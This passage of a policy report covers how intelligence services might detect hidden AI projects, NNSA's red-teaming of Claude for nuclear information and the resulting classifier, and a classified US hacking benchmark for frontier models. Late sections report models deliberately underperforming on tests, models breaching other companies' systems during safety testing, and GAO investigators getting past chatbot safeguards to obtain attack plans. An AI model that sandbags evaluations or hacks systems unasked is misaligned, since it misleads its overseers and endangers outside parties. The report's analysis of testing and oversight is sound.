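- North Korea's program, restarted after a freeze that lasted from 1994 to 2002

The list shows that intelligence services and inspectors can find well-hidden projects, but it cannot include any that nobody found. Nuclear programs also take years to produce a weapon, which gives searchers time to find them.

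An AI project may give intelligence services much less time. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, discusses whether detection would come soon enough to be useful. In the worked example, a service that needed three months to notice the site after the power came on would find a finished model, and the owner could already have copied the weights elsewhere. To stop the training, the service would have to notice the chip purchases or the construction. If the country used a data center it had built openly years earlier for another purpose, there might be no construction to notice.

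Some researchers are more optimistic, but their proposals depend on cooperation. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that checking compliance with rules on AI in data centers appears possible within a few years, given serious effort. One version of its plan involves installing special hardware in the data centers and building a separate computing facility that both sides have verified. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checking, most of which need access to the chips, the site or the staff. National intelligence is one of the six, and they consider it useful partly because a country can do it alone. They treat satellite images only as a supplement because a determined state could evade them.

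### What collection cannot see

Developing new methods for training AI leaves almost no physical trace. Scher cites a study of the innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half required less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. At the power use assumed in the worked example, eight chips draw about 12 kilowatts, as much as ten homes. Research on this scale fits in an office, so it is as hard to detect by satellite as it is to restrict through secrecy laws.

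Even so, Scher notes that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A group that wants to know whether its method works at the frontier eventually needs many more chips, which make it easier to find. How much this helps detection depends on how far a secret group can get before then, and on whether it can learn what it needs from large experiments that others have published.

Satellites could also miss training that is split between several sites. The two-year-old version of the worked example needs 33 MW, which a project could divide among five sites of under 7 MW each, all below the satellite limit. Baker and colleagues report growing success with distributed training. They think tracking chips from the factory and encouraging whistleblowers could still work, because splitting up the training doesn't reduce the number of chips or people involved.

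Collection also reveals little about what a model will do. An analyst can estimate from power and chip counts how much computation went into a model, and so guess roughly how capable it is, but can't tell from those figures whether it will refuse to help with weapons or whether its developer can control it. Someone has to test the model to find out. An intelligence service could learn the results from an intercepted report or an employee, or it could steal the model and test it, but only after the model has been built.

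The NSA is restricted to foreign intelligence, which leaves another gap because American companies build many of the strongest models. The agency might therefore know more about a secret laboratory abroad than about an unannounced training run in the United States, unless the company chose to tell the agency about it.

### Sharing the evidence

If an intelligence service finds a hidden AI development site, it has to persuade other countries that the site is real before they will act, and the evidence may expose how the service knows. If a government plays a recording of an intercepted call, the people on the call will stop using that line. Revealing a detail that only six people knew can get an informant arrested. Even a satellite photograph shows a rival how sharp the camera is.

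If a government withholds its evidence, other governments have to trust its claims. In 2003 the United States presented intercepts, satellite images and informants' accounts to the UN Security Council as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction. Much of the case was wrong, and inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. Any government that accuses a rival of hiding a data center will have to persuade others who remember this. Baker and colleagues say one of the main disadvantages of intelligence is that third parties have difficulty checking it.

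One solution is to use secret intelligence to decide where to look for evidence that can be made public. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has done this with tips from governments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the case of Iran's undeclared enrichment, in which states gave the agency satellite images and documents. The paper's draft treaty would share everything its inspectors learn with the United States and China, so that each could check the other using both those findings and its own intelligence. It also borrows a rule from Cold War arms control that forbids each side from interfering with the other's satellites and similar means of verification.

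Large sites are the easiest to detect, because anyone can buy commercial satellite images that show their cooling towers. For a small site in an ordinary building, the evidence might be one informant and a few messages. Inspectors would have to enter the building to confirm it, and no AI treaty gives them the right to do so.

### What the June 2026 memorandum asks for

Section 4(e) of the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a presidential memorandum of June 5, requires the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize "the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies", from chips and data centers to finished applications. This priority also covers foreign AI governance and policies. The secretary of state must develop a strategy for working with allies against threats from foreign AI and share the findings with them "as appropriate".

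The clause is mainly about competition. It concerns foreign AI that threatens American "national security, economic security, and strategic competitiveness", and two of those three are about economic and strategic position. The clause does not mention accidents, loss of control or weak safeguards. The memorandum's opening section promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". Elsewhere the memorandum calls for reliable and controllable AI, but only in the government's own systems.

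The term "national security" is broad enough to cover a foreign model that could help terrorists or escape its developer's control, so the clause allows collection on safety. Much of the raw intelligence, such as reports of chip shipments or new power lines, would be useful to analysts concerned with either competition or safety. Both would need to know how good the foreign model is and when it will be ready, but safety analysts would also need to know how the laboratory tests its models, who can shut them down and whether it plans to publish the weights. Satellites can't collect that information, and intelligence services are unlikely to assign their few well-placed informants to these safety questions unless someone makes them a priority.

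## Nuclear weapons experts testing chatbots and filtering their answers

Testing what a chatbot will tell users about nuclear weapons requires someone who can judge whether its answers are correct. In April 2024, NNSA began testing Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The work led to a filter that Anthropic runs on public conversations, and it is the best documented case of a nuclear weapons agency helping to secure a public AI system. Most of the documentation comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in making the project look good.

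### Testing Claude in a top secret cloud

NNSA staff red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet and then its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trying to draw out information that could help someone make a weapon. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* described the project in November 2024 as a pilot that would run until the following February. The testers worked on a computer system approved for Top Secret material, and Anthropic believed that nobody had run a frontier model on such a system before. Anthropic relied on an existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use.

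The public website would have been unsuitable for this testing because the questions themselves may be secret. A weapons designer who wants to know whether Claude will reveal a particular detail has to ask about that detail. On the public website, the question and Claude's answer would end up on company servers, where engineers without clearances could read them. A correct answer might count as Restricted Data.

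Grading the answers also takes people with clearances. Suppose Claude gives three different figures for the same part of a warhead. All three look plausible to an engineer at Anthropic. An NNSA designer can see that two are nonsense and the third is correct and secret, but she can't tell the engineer which is which without giving away the secret. Even saying that one of them is a problem would narrow it down. A university physicist could discuss the answers freely, but wouldn't know which figure matches a real weapon.

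Anthropic did not disclose what the pilot found, so outsiders don't know whether either model gave a dangerous answer. The company's later decision to build a filter doesn't show that one did, since a cautious company might build a filter even if neither had.

### Turning secret knowledge into a list

After a year of red-teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may be about developing a weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic's technical account, NNSA based the list on its red-teaming and kept it at a classification level that allowed the company's staff to use it. The account doesn't include any of the indicators.

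An indicator can name a topic without revealing sensitive information about it. For example, a company could use the hypothetical indicator "the user asks for the dimensions of a weapon component" without learning the dimensions. The Energy Department has long applied the same idea to paper documents, using a list of subject areas and key words to help staff recognize possible Restricted Data.

However, a list that can be shared has to be somewhat vague, because indicators that are too specific would reveal which details matter in a real weapon. Indicators that are too general also catch harmless conversations. When the difference between a harmless question and a dangerous one depends on a secret, Anthropic's filter can't distinguish them as well as the experts who wrote the list can.

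Anthropic's staff used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories as they happen, much as a spam filter sorts incoming email. Real conversations already graded by experts would have been the ideal test, but Anthropic had to protect its users' data and NNSA had to protect classified information, so they used artificial prompts. Anthropic took examples from NNSA and generated hundreds more, some harmful and some benign, then ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA. The agency's staff checked whether the labels were right, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process.

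### What the test results show

The test used more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier flagged 94.8% of the harmful prompts and none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

The two kinds of error are easy to confuse. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* originally reported that the classifier had mislabeled 5.2% of benign conversations as harmful, but was corrected to say that it had missed 5.2% of harmful ones.

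A result of zero false alarms sounds impressive, but its value depends on how many benign prompts were in the test. Anthropic's account doesn't give the number, though the percentages make it possible to estimate. Every error was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed. If *h* is the share of prompts that were harmful, then:

5.2% × *h* = 3.8%, so *h* ≈ 73%

The other 27% were benign, which is about 80 prompts out of 300.

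Statisticians have a shortcut for this situation, called the rule of three. If the true false-alarm rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* benign prompts is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. By convention, the upper limit for *f* is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving for *f* gives approximately 3 ÷ *n*:

3 ÷ 80 = 3.75%

So the test does not rule out a classifier that wrongly flags one benign conversation in 27. The true rate may be much lower, but 80 prompts are too few to show it. Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 benign prompts with no false alarms to show that the rate was below 0.1%. The detection rate is more certain because it is based on about 220 harmful prompts. The usual margin of error puts it between 91% and 97%.

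These limits also depend on real conversations resembling the test prompts. Anthropic built the classifier from NNSA's list and generated the prompts from NNSA's examples, so the test mainly shows that the classifier recognizes what NNSA told the company to look for. It is weak evidence that the classifier would catch a careful user who asks for engineering help in small pieces and never mentions a weapon.

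### Why most flags would be false

Even a low false-alarm rate causes trouble when the thing to be detected is rare. Suppose that users have 10 million conversations about nuclear subjects and that one in 100,000 is dangerous. That rate is an assumption chosen for illustration. It means 100 dangerous conversations, of which a classifier with a 95% detection rate catches 95. If the classifier also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless conversations, it produces about 100,000 false alarms:

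95 ÷ (95 + 100,000) ≈ 0.1%

Only about one flag in a thousand would be real. Doctors face the same problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease.

| False-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Dangerous conversations flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75% (upper limit from the test) | 375,000 | 95 | 0.03% |
| 1% | 100,000 | 95 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 95 | 0.9% |
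| 0.01% | 1,000 | 95 | 9% |

Perfect detection would add only five real flags to each row. Reducing false alarms does much more to make a flag meaningful.

The harm from false alarms depends on what the company does with a flag. If it blocks the answer, 100,000 people with harmless questions get a refusal, which is annoying but tolerable. If employees review every flag for five minutes, they need more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of one person's full-time work, to find the 95 real cases. If the company reports every flag to the government, 100,000 innocent people would be suspected of building a bomb.

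A second check helps a lot. If it dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real cases, about 1,000 false alarms and 90 real cases remain. Roughly one flag in 12 is then real, and a small team could review them all. This only works if the second check doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

### What the classifier found in real conversations

When Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, the company was running it experimentally on a percentage of Claude's traffic, alongside a second check it calls hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together.

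When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. The second system analyzed those conversations together and correctly identified them as harmless. Anthropic did not publish the classifier's false-alarm rate in real use.

The classifier also caught some harmful prompts written by Anthropic's own red-teamers. They were running routine tests and did not know that the classifier was in use, so this was a fair but small blind test. These are the only correct detections described in the company's account. It includes no cases of users who really wanted a weapon, though there may have been none to catch.

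The company also does not give a detection rate for real traffic. That rate would be very hard to measure, because someone would have to search the conversations the classifier had not flagged for dangerous ones. At a rate of one dangerous conversation in 100,000, a reviewer would have to read about a million nuclear conversations to find ten. Artificial prompts are a poor substitute for real ones, but there may be no other practical way to measure missed cases.

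### Whether chatbots pose a nuclear threat

One objection to testing and filtering chatbots is that a chatbot can't supply plutonium or enriched uranium. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* models how AI might speed up a weapons program. In the model, AI quickly shortens the design work, but material production and the laws of physics set hard limits on how much time it can save.

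Critics can also argue that the science is already public. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* describes John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate and self-described below-average physics student who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work anyway. His case and that of the young physicists who designed a credible bomb for Livermore in the 1960s suggest that determined people could produce a basic design long before chatbots. If so, a filter withholds information that the public can already find in a good library.

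Both objections are strongest against a narrow version of the threat, in which an amateur asks for a bomb design. Making plutonium or enriched uranium also takes knowledge. Pakistan's enrichment program relied on centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from a European company in the 1970s, which were valuable because centrifuges are hard to build. A chatbot that helped a new program solve its engineering problems could ease the shortage of material. NNSA's public statement about the pilot also mentioned radiological risks. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so it doesn't need plutonium or enriched uranium.

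Publicly available facts are also less useful to a beginner than a patient expert who can select and explain them. Phillips had access to a university physics department. A chatbot can answer follow-up questions at any hour and point out mistakes. But it could also waste a weapons team's time by giving wrong details that sound right, and a team without experts would have trouble noticing the errors.

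The two sides also disagree about how capable AI will become. The proliferation paper includes a "Limited AI" scenario in which models level off at about the ability of a capable graduate student. It also argues that progress often surprises even the best-informed experts, and that models which produce original science would no longer be limited by their training data. The cryptography results of 2026 support that argument, since Claude models found attacks that human specialists had not published. But those results were in mathematics, where a researcher can check an idea on a computer, while much of weapons engineering depends on experiments with materials that a chatbot and its user don't have.

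The value of the filter depends most on who is using the chatbot. A terrorist group usually lacks the nuclear material to build a weapon. An established weapons program has its own physicists and can run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no filter applies. The filter is most likely to affect users between these two, perhaps a government in the early stages of a secret program or a company supplying it with parts, though they could also try another chatbot.

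For now the filter probably prevents very little, but its drawbacks are also small, mainly some wrongly flagged conversations and the time it takes from a few experts. The testing behind it is easier to justify, because NNSA's experts would be among the few people able to recognize a future model that could give serious help with a weapon, and they are more likely to do so early if they test each new generation.

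Filtering public chatbots also does not prevent other AI systems from leaking sensitive nuclear information. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) examines the risks of using generative AI to license nuclear plants, including the risk of spreading weapons technology. Companies and regulators doing this work may need to give AI systems sensitive technical documents, which those systems could leak.

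### Whether other developers use it

Anthropic presented the project as a "blueprint" for other developers and promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. In the announcement, Anthropic did not name any company that had agreed to do so, and it left the choice to each developer.

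The classifier is technically easy for another developer to adopt. It analyzes the text of a conversation, so it should work whichever model produced the answers. The developer would still have to decide what to do with the flags and pay for the computing and the reviewers. It would also need help keeping the indicators current from NNSA, which has a limited number of experts to spare.

The tool is of little use for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it. If a capable open-weight model answers the questions that Claude's filter catches, a determined user can switch to it.

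### Whether the work survived the 2026 dispute

In February 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Energy Department was a significant user. Claude was available throughout Lawrence Livermore, one of the three weapons laboratories, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

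An NNSA spokesperson said in March that the department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology", according to Salem (2026) in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*. The department did not answer FedScoop's questions about plans to phase out Claude. Later that month a judge halted the government-wide order, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*, but her ruling did not require any agency to keep working with the company. Courts have since disagreed about the Pentagon's separate decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reported a victory for the company in August, and Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, reported a defeat in September.

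It is unclear whether NNSA still tests Claude. The classifier works either way, because Anthropic runs it on its own systems and already has the list of indicators. But without NNSA, the company would have nobody with the right clearance to update the list or check whether a new model had learned something dangerous.

The dispute also exposed a flaw in the arrangement. An order to stop all use of a company's technology, read literally, bans testing it for dangers to the public. The government can replace Claude with another chatbot for office work, but the public will keep using Claude, so there is still reason to test it.

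In June 2026, NNSA announced a cloud system for Secret and Restricted Data, built with Amazon Web Services (NNSA, 2026). The agency could in principle use such a system to test models from any developer that agreed to take part.

### Biology and chemistry

Anthropic suggested that other areas of national security could copy the partnership. The company was already filtering conversations about biological and chemical weapons. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), published three months before the nuclear announcement, describes safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, including real-time classifiers. Anthropic introduced these stricter protections with its Claude Opus 4 model, which had clearly outperformed an earlier model on some tasks that stand in for weapons work. Anthropic intends them for models that could "significantly assist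 individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, making or using such weapons.

The nuclear project added a way to use secret knowledge in a public filter. Biology has less need for this because no law makes biological research secret from the moment it exists, and thousands of university scientists without clearances can judge whether an answer about a virus is right. In chemistry, a company can start from the Chemical Weapons Convention's public lists of controlled chemicals. Governments do have some relevant secrets, such as the records of old weapons programs and intelligence about what terrorists have tried. An agency could turn these into indicators the same way NNSA did.

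False alarms would be a bigger problem in biology. Doctors, nurses, students and vaccine researchers ask about dangerous microbes for ordinary reasons, and they probably far outnumber the people who ask about nuclear physics. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of their conversations would interrupt a lot of useful work, so a biology filter needs to be tested on many more than 80 benign prompts before anyone relies on it.

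## Classified hacking tests before a model is released

NNSA tested Claude under an arrangement with one company. For hacking tests, the US government has tried to set up a standing procedure that any willing developer can use. The procedure is based on section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026.

### What section 3 sets up

Three departments share the job of building the hacking test: the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the NSA director, and the Department of Homeland Security acting through CISA. The order published by the White House gave them 60 days to create a "classified benchmarking process" for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, in this case secret, that testers give to every model to compare their scores. One task might be to find a flaw in a program, and another to break into a practice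 network.

The departments also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. Under the order, the NSA director makes that determination, but must first consult the national cyber director (the president's cybersecurity adviser), the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA, and officials from the Department of War. NIST, the parent of the civilian testing center, advises on the design of the process, but the director doesn't have to consult it on this determination.

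Read strictly, the sentence has the director decide the threshold but doesn't name anyone to rule on each model. Most readers assume the director does both. The law firm Ropes & Gray called it a significant choice to have an intelligence agency lead the evaluation of commercial AI.

The same officials had to design a voluntary framework, under which a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development meets the definition
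- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure

An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The White House abandoned a planned signing and then issued a revised order, according to *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway newsletter, 2026).

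The order's bar on mandatory licensing, preclearance and permits applies only to section 3, so it does not change the government's powers under other laws.

### An imagined model in the process

Suppose a company called Alder has trained a model called Heron. Alder plans to give Heron to 50 security firms on March 1 and to the public on April 15.

1. In January, Alder decides whether to ask if Heron is a covered frontier model. It may decline, and the procedure then ends.
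2. If Alder asks, testers have to run Heron on the benchmark. The order provides for access only to models that are already "covered", so the framework presumably settles how this earlier test works. Alder may refuse to supply a version without safeguards, though the score would then mean less.
3. The NSA director decides that Heron is covered. Alder can't decline the designation, but the designation alone doesn't oblige it to do anything.
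4. Officials ask for the full 30 days of access, starting on January 30. Alder may offer ten days, or none if it dislikes the terms for protecting its secrets.
5. Alder and the officials choose the trusted partners together. The order doesn't settle who wins a disagreement, so Alder can presumably insist on its own list or drop the partner stage.
6. Alder releases Heron to the partners on March 1 and to the public on April 15. It may keep to these dates even if the testers found something alarming, because section 3 gives nobody the power to stop it.

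In this example, the government gets Heron 75 days before the public does. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. If a company planned to launch directly to the public, there would be no partner release to count from.

A developer that takes part has little chance to dispute the result. Officials share their assessments only "as appropriate", and the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the order sets no deadline for them to answer. The firm adds that a developer would struggle to challenge a designation when the record is classified and the order defines no standard. The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

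Companies still have reasons to join. They get a say in who receives early access, and they may learn something about their own model. Ropes & Gray warns that companies that stay out could face informal pressure, and that a voluntary scheme with many members tends to become the expected standard. It also thinks a foreign developer could get into trouble in its own country for giving its model to an American spy agency.

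### How voluntary it was in June

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic took both offline. Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026).

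OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models on the same day, June 26. It had planned an open launch but limited access at the administration's request. O'Brien writes that only customers approved by the administration could use the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave a milder account, saying it had shared the partners' participation with the government. The company called the limits temporary and said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

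*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, cites these events as evidence that the process is voluntary in name only. The center argues that OpenAI agreed because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, though OpenAI could also have agreed because it shared the officials' worries or wanted to stay on good terms with them. The center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects mainly that the president is controlling releases in secret, without a statute.

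Both cases show that a developer deciding whether to decline also has to consider what the Commerce Department might do next. But they came before the framework was finished, so they aren't evidence of how the framework itself works.

### The civilian tests that came first

In October 2024 President Biden issued NSM-25, a national security memorandum on AI. It assigned classified testing to the agencies that held the relevant secrets, with NSA testing for hacking risks and the Energy Department for nuclear and radiological risks. The civilian AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, was the companies' main contact for voluntary tests. Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026. The executive order gave NSA's hacking tests a new basis, but it doesn't mention testing for nuclear risks.

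The institute had meanwhile set up a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), with a civilian chair, so that agencies could share experts and test models together. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists NSA, CISA, the National Institutes of Health and ten Energy Department laboratories among the founding members. The taskforce's subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, hacking and conventional military capabilities. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026.

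That month CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The agreements allow government tests before and after a model's release. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that CAISI would test the three companies' models in classified environments and study versions with weakened or no safeguards.

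Testers want those versions because refusals can hide ability. A model that refuses every hacking task scores zero, but anyone who gets past the refusals can still use its hacking skills.

By that time CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, and the government already had agreements with the leading developers, access to models before release, classified places to test them and a way to bring in NSA's experts. NSA could already have contributed much of its knowledge of real intrusions and unpublished software flaws through TRAINS, so the order's bigger change was to give NSA the decision.

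In June officials told the civilian center to pause its public reports while the order took effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In November the center still had no permanent head, and its budget was about $10 million a year, according to *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, an Associated Press article carried by the Peruvian newspaper El Comercio.

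### The August framework

On August 3 the White House announced that officials had finished the framework by the deadline, but would not describe its contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the same companies had not yet seen the details shortly before officials were due to brief them on August 4. Both reports can be true if the draft changed or covered only part of the final text.

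The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, which contains the terms of participation. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Only companies in the process would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). A developer that officials had not briefed would therefore have to decide whether to join without reading the terms.

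Smaller AI companies complained, and critics said the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objected that the framework would not disclose the criteria, the trusted partners or even the companies invited. In early September, Hale (2026) reported that the advocacy group Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies over the undisclosed framework (*Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The White House had still not published it on September 10, according to CBS News.

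The choice of trusted partners may affect more people than any other part of the framework. A bank with early access to a strong hacking model can find its own weaknesses before criminals do, while its competitor has to wait. Outsiders don't know what makes a company eligible, or whether an allied government could be a partner. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical in which officials secretly let the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election and keep it from the Democrats.

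Publishing the criteria would solve part of this problem at little risk to security. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST, in consultation with NSA and CISA, write criteria based on what an organization does. An attacker would learn almost nothing about the hacking test from a rule that electricity companies above a certain size qualify.

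### Why leaving out open-weight models matters

The exclusion of open-weight models may be temporary. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials told developers at the August briefing they were considering whether to add open-weight models.

Part of the procedure is poorly suited to open-weight models. A developer can give a closed model to the government, then to 50 security firms and then to the public, because it controls who has access. The developer of an open-weight model loses that control on the day it publishes the weights. Some developers of open models are Chinese companies, which are unlikely to send NSA an unreleased model.

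NSA could still test an American open-weight model before the developer publishes its weights, using the same tasks and scoring. The result would matter more, because the developer can't recall the weights afterward.

### Signs that the program is running

In August, NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to every model, one of the clearest public signs of activity in this area. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* reports that he described many conversations with frontier companies but didn't name them or say whether any had given NSA an unreleased model. The article also notes that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government network, or receiving one for security tests. Only some of these would involve testing a model to protect the public.

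Neither NSA nor any developer appears to have publicly named a covered frontier model. GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5 are the closest known cases, but both were restricted before the framework was complete, and nobody has said publicly that either was tested on the classified benchmark. The program may be testing models quietly, as one would expect from its design, or it may have barely started.

In November the White House replaced Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director who had put the order into effect, with Kirsten Davies, chief information officer at the Defense Department. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* quoted an unnamed source as saying that Trump supported firing Cairncross because he lacked the credentials for the job. Davies previously ran cybersecurity at large companies, so she may be better placed to question NSA's technical judgments,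 but the order requires the NSA director only to consult her.

### What secret test items protect

Keeping test items secret makes the scores more reliable. Suppose that a benchmark has 100 hacking tasks and a threshold of 50, and that a model can solve 30 out of every 100 tasks of this kind. If 40 tasks and their solutions leak onto the internet and into the model's training data, it may reproduce those 40 from memory and solve 30% of the other 60:

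40 + (0.3 × 60) = 58

If the benchmark's tasks leak, a model can pass the threshold without the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure. A leak can also help a developer avoid designation. Suppose a stronger model can solve 60 of the 100 tasks, and its developer has seen 20 of those 60. The developer could train the model to fail those 20, so that it scores 40 but remains almost as good at breaking into real networks.

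Civilian testers also have to keep test data away from models, and they do it without classification. In October 2026, the company Scale AI released DualChem, a 600-question chemistry benchmark it made with the civilian center. Scale withheld the test data because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, a company official said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. It still announced results for about 30 models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly. The best model scored roughly 67%.

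A test needs to be classified when its task is dangerous to publish or reveals something about NSA. A realistic task could use a flaw that nobody has repaired yet, which would help criminals if published. It could also copy a technique that NSA has seen a foreign intelligence service use, and publishing the task would warn that service that NSA knows about the technique.

The case for keeping the threshold secret is weaker than the case for keeping the tasks secret. A developer that knew the threshold could train its model to score just below it, but it would also need to know the tasks to do so reliably. Developers also have legitimate reasons to want to know the threshold, since they have to plan launches months ahead. The order allows officials to share assessments with them.

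Someone outside the team that writes a secret test also needs to check it for mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists objects that NSA both sets the standard and judges models by it. It suggests adding assessors from federally funded research centers such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure buildings and staff who can handle classified work. These centers depend on government sponsors, often the Defense Department, rather than on money from AI developers, so they would be more independent of the companies than of NSA. Even so, they could catch a broken task or a badly chosen threshold without making either public.

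### What a hacking score leaves out

A score depends on how hard the testers try. Suppose that a model succeeds at a particular break-in on 5% of its attempts. A tester who lets it try once will usually record a failure. If each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

Because a criminal can pay for 50 attempts, the threshold is of little use unless the testers also specify the number of attempts, the computing budget and the tools the model may use. There is good reason to involve NSA's operators, who probably know better than most people what a patient attacker would do.

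Danger in other fields does not trigger a designation, so a model that is mediocre at hacking could fall below the threshold even if it gives expert help with a virus or a nerve agent. In the DualChem tests, models often identified a chemistry question as potentially harmful and answered it anyway. CAISSI can test for these dangers under its own agreements, but the order provides no early access or partner stage for a model that is dangerous only in biology or chemistry.

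The benchmark also measures a model's ability, whereas the public uses a model with safeguards. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tested four public products in spring 2026: Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that investigators got around the safeguards and obtained usable attack information from each product in less than 12 hours. They tested two of the products with a scenario involving an explosive device and the other two with an attack on the electrical grid. GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable, although its investigators had also drawn on other sources and their own experience. GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for the results to be statistically significant.

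A high hacking score can't show whether a product's safeguards would withstand the kind of pressure GAO applied, and a product whose model scores low may still give advice on explosives. Testing the finished product as well would help, but the developer may change its filters every week, so one test before release would soon be out of date.

A model may recognize that it is being tested and deliberately perform below its ability, which is hard to detect. Testers can trust a high score, because the model actually broke into the practice network, but a low score may understate what it can do. They can check for this by briefly training a copy of the model on similar tasks and seeing whether its score rises more than so little training should produce. This requires much deeper access than sending the model questions, and the developer may refuse to grant it.

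A hacking score also doesn't measure whether a model will attack something without being asked. In August Meta became the third major developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing, Nolan reported. Two models can have the same score even if one hacks only the practice target and the other looks for a way out of the test.

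Testing on a classified network should reduce the risk to outside companies, because such networks are normally separate from the public internet. But a model that escaped the test environment might reach government secrets, so NSA would also have to isolate the model from the rest of the agency's network.

The government handles these unrequested actions separately from the benchmark. The October guidance on control incidents is voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The companies that signed the White House's AI accord agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and to announce a process for checking that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditor could examine behavior that a hacking score does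 not measure. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and the commitments do not give the auditor NSA's knowledge of real attacks.

### After a worrying result

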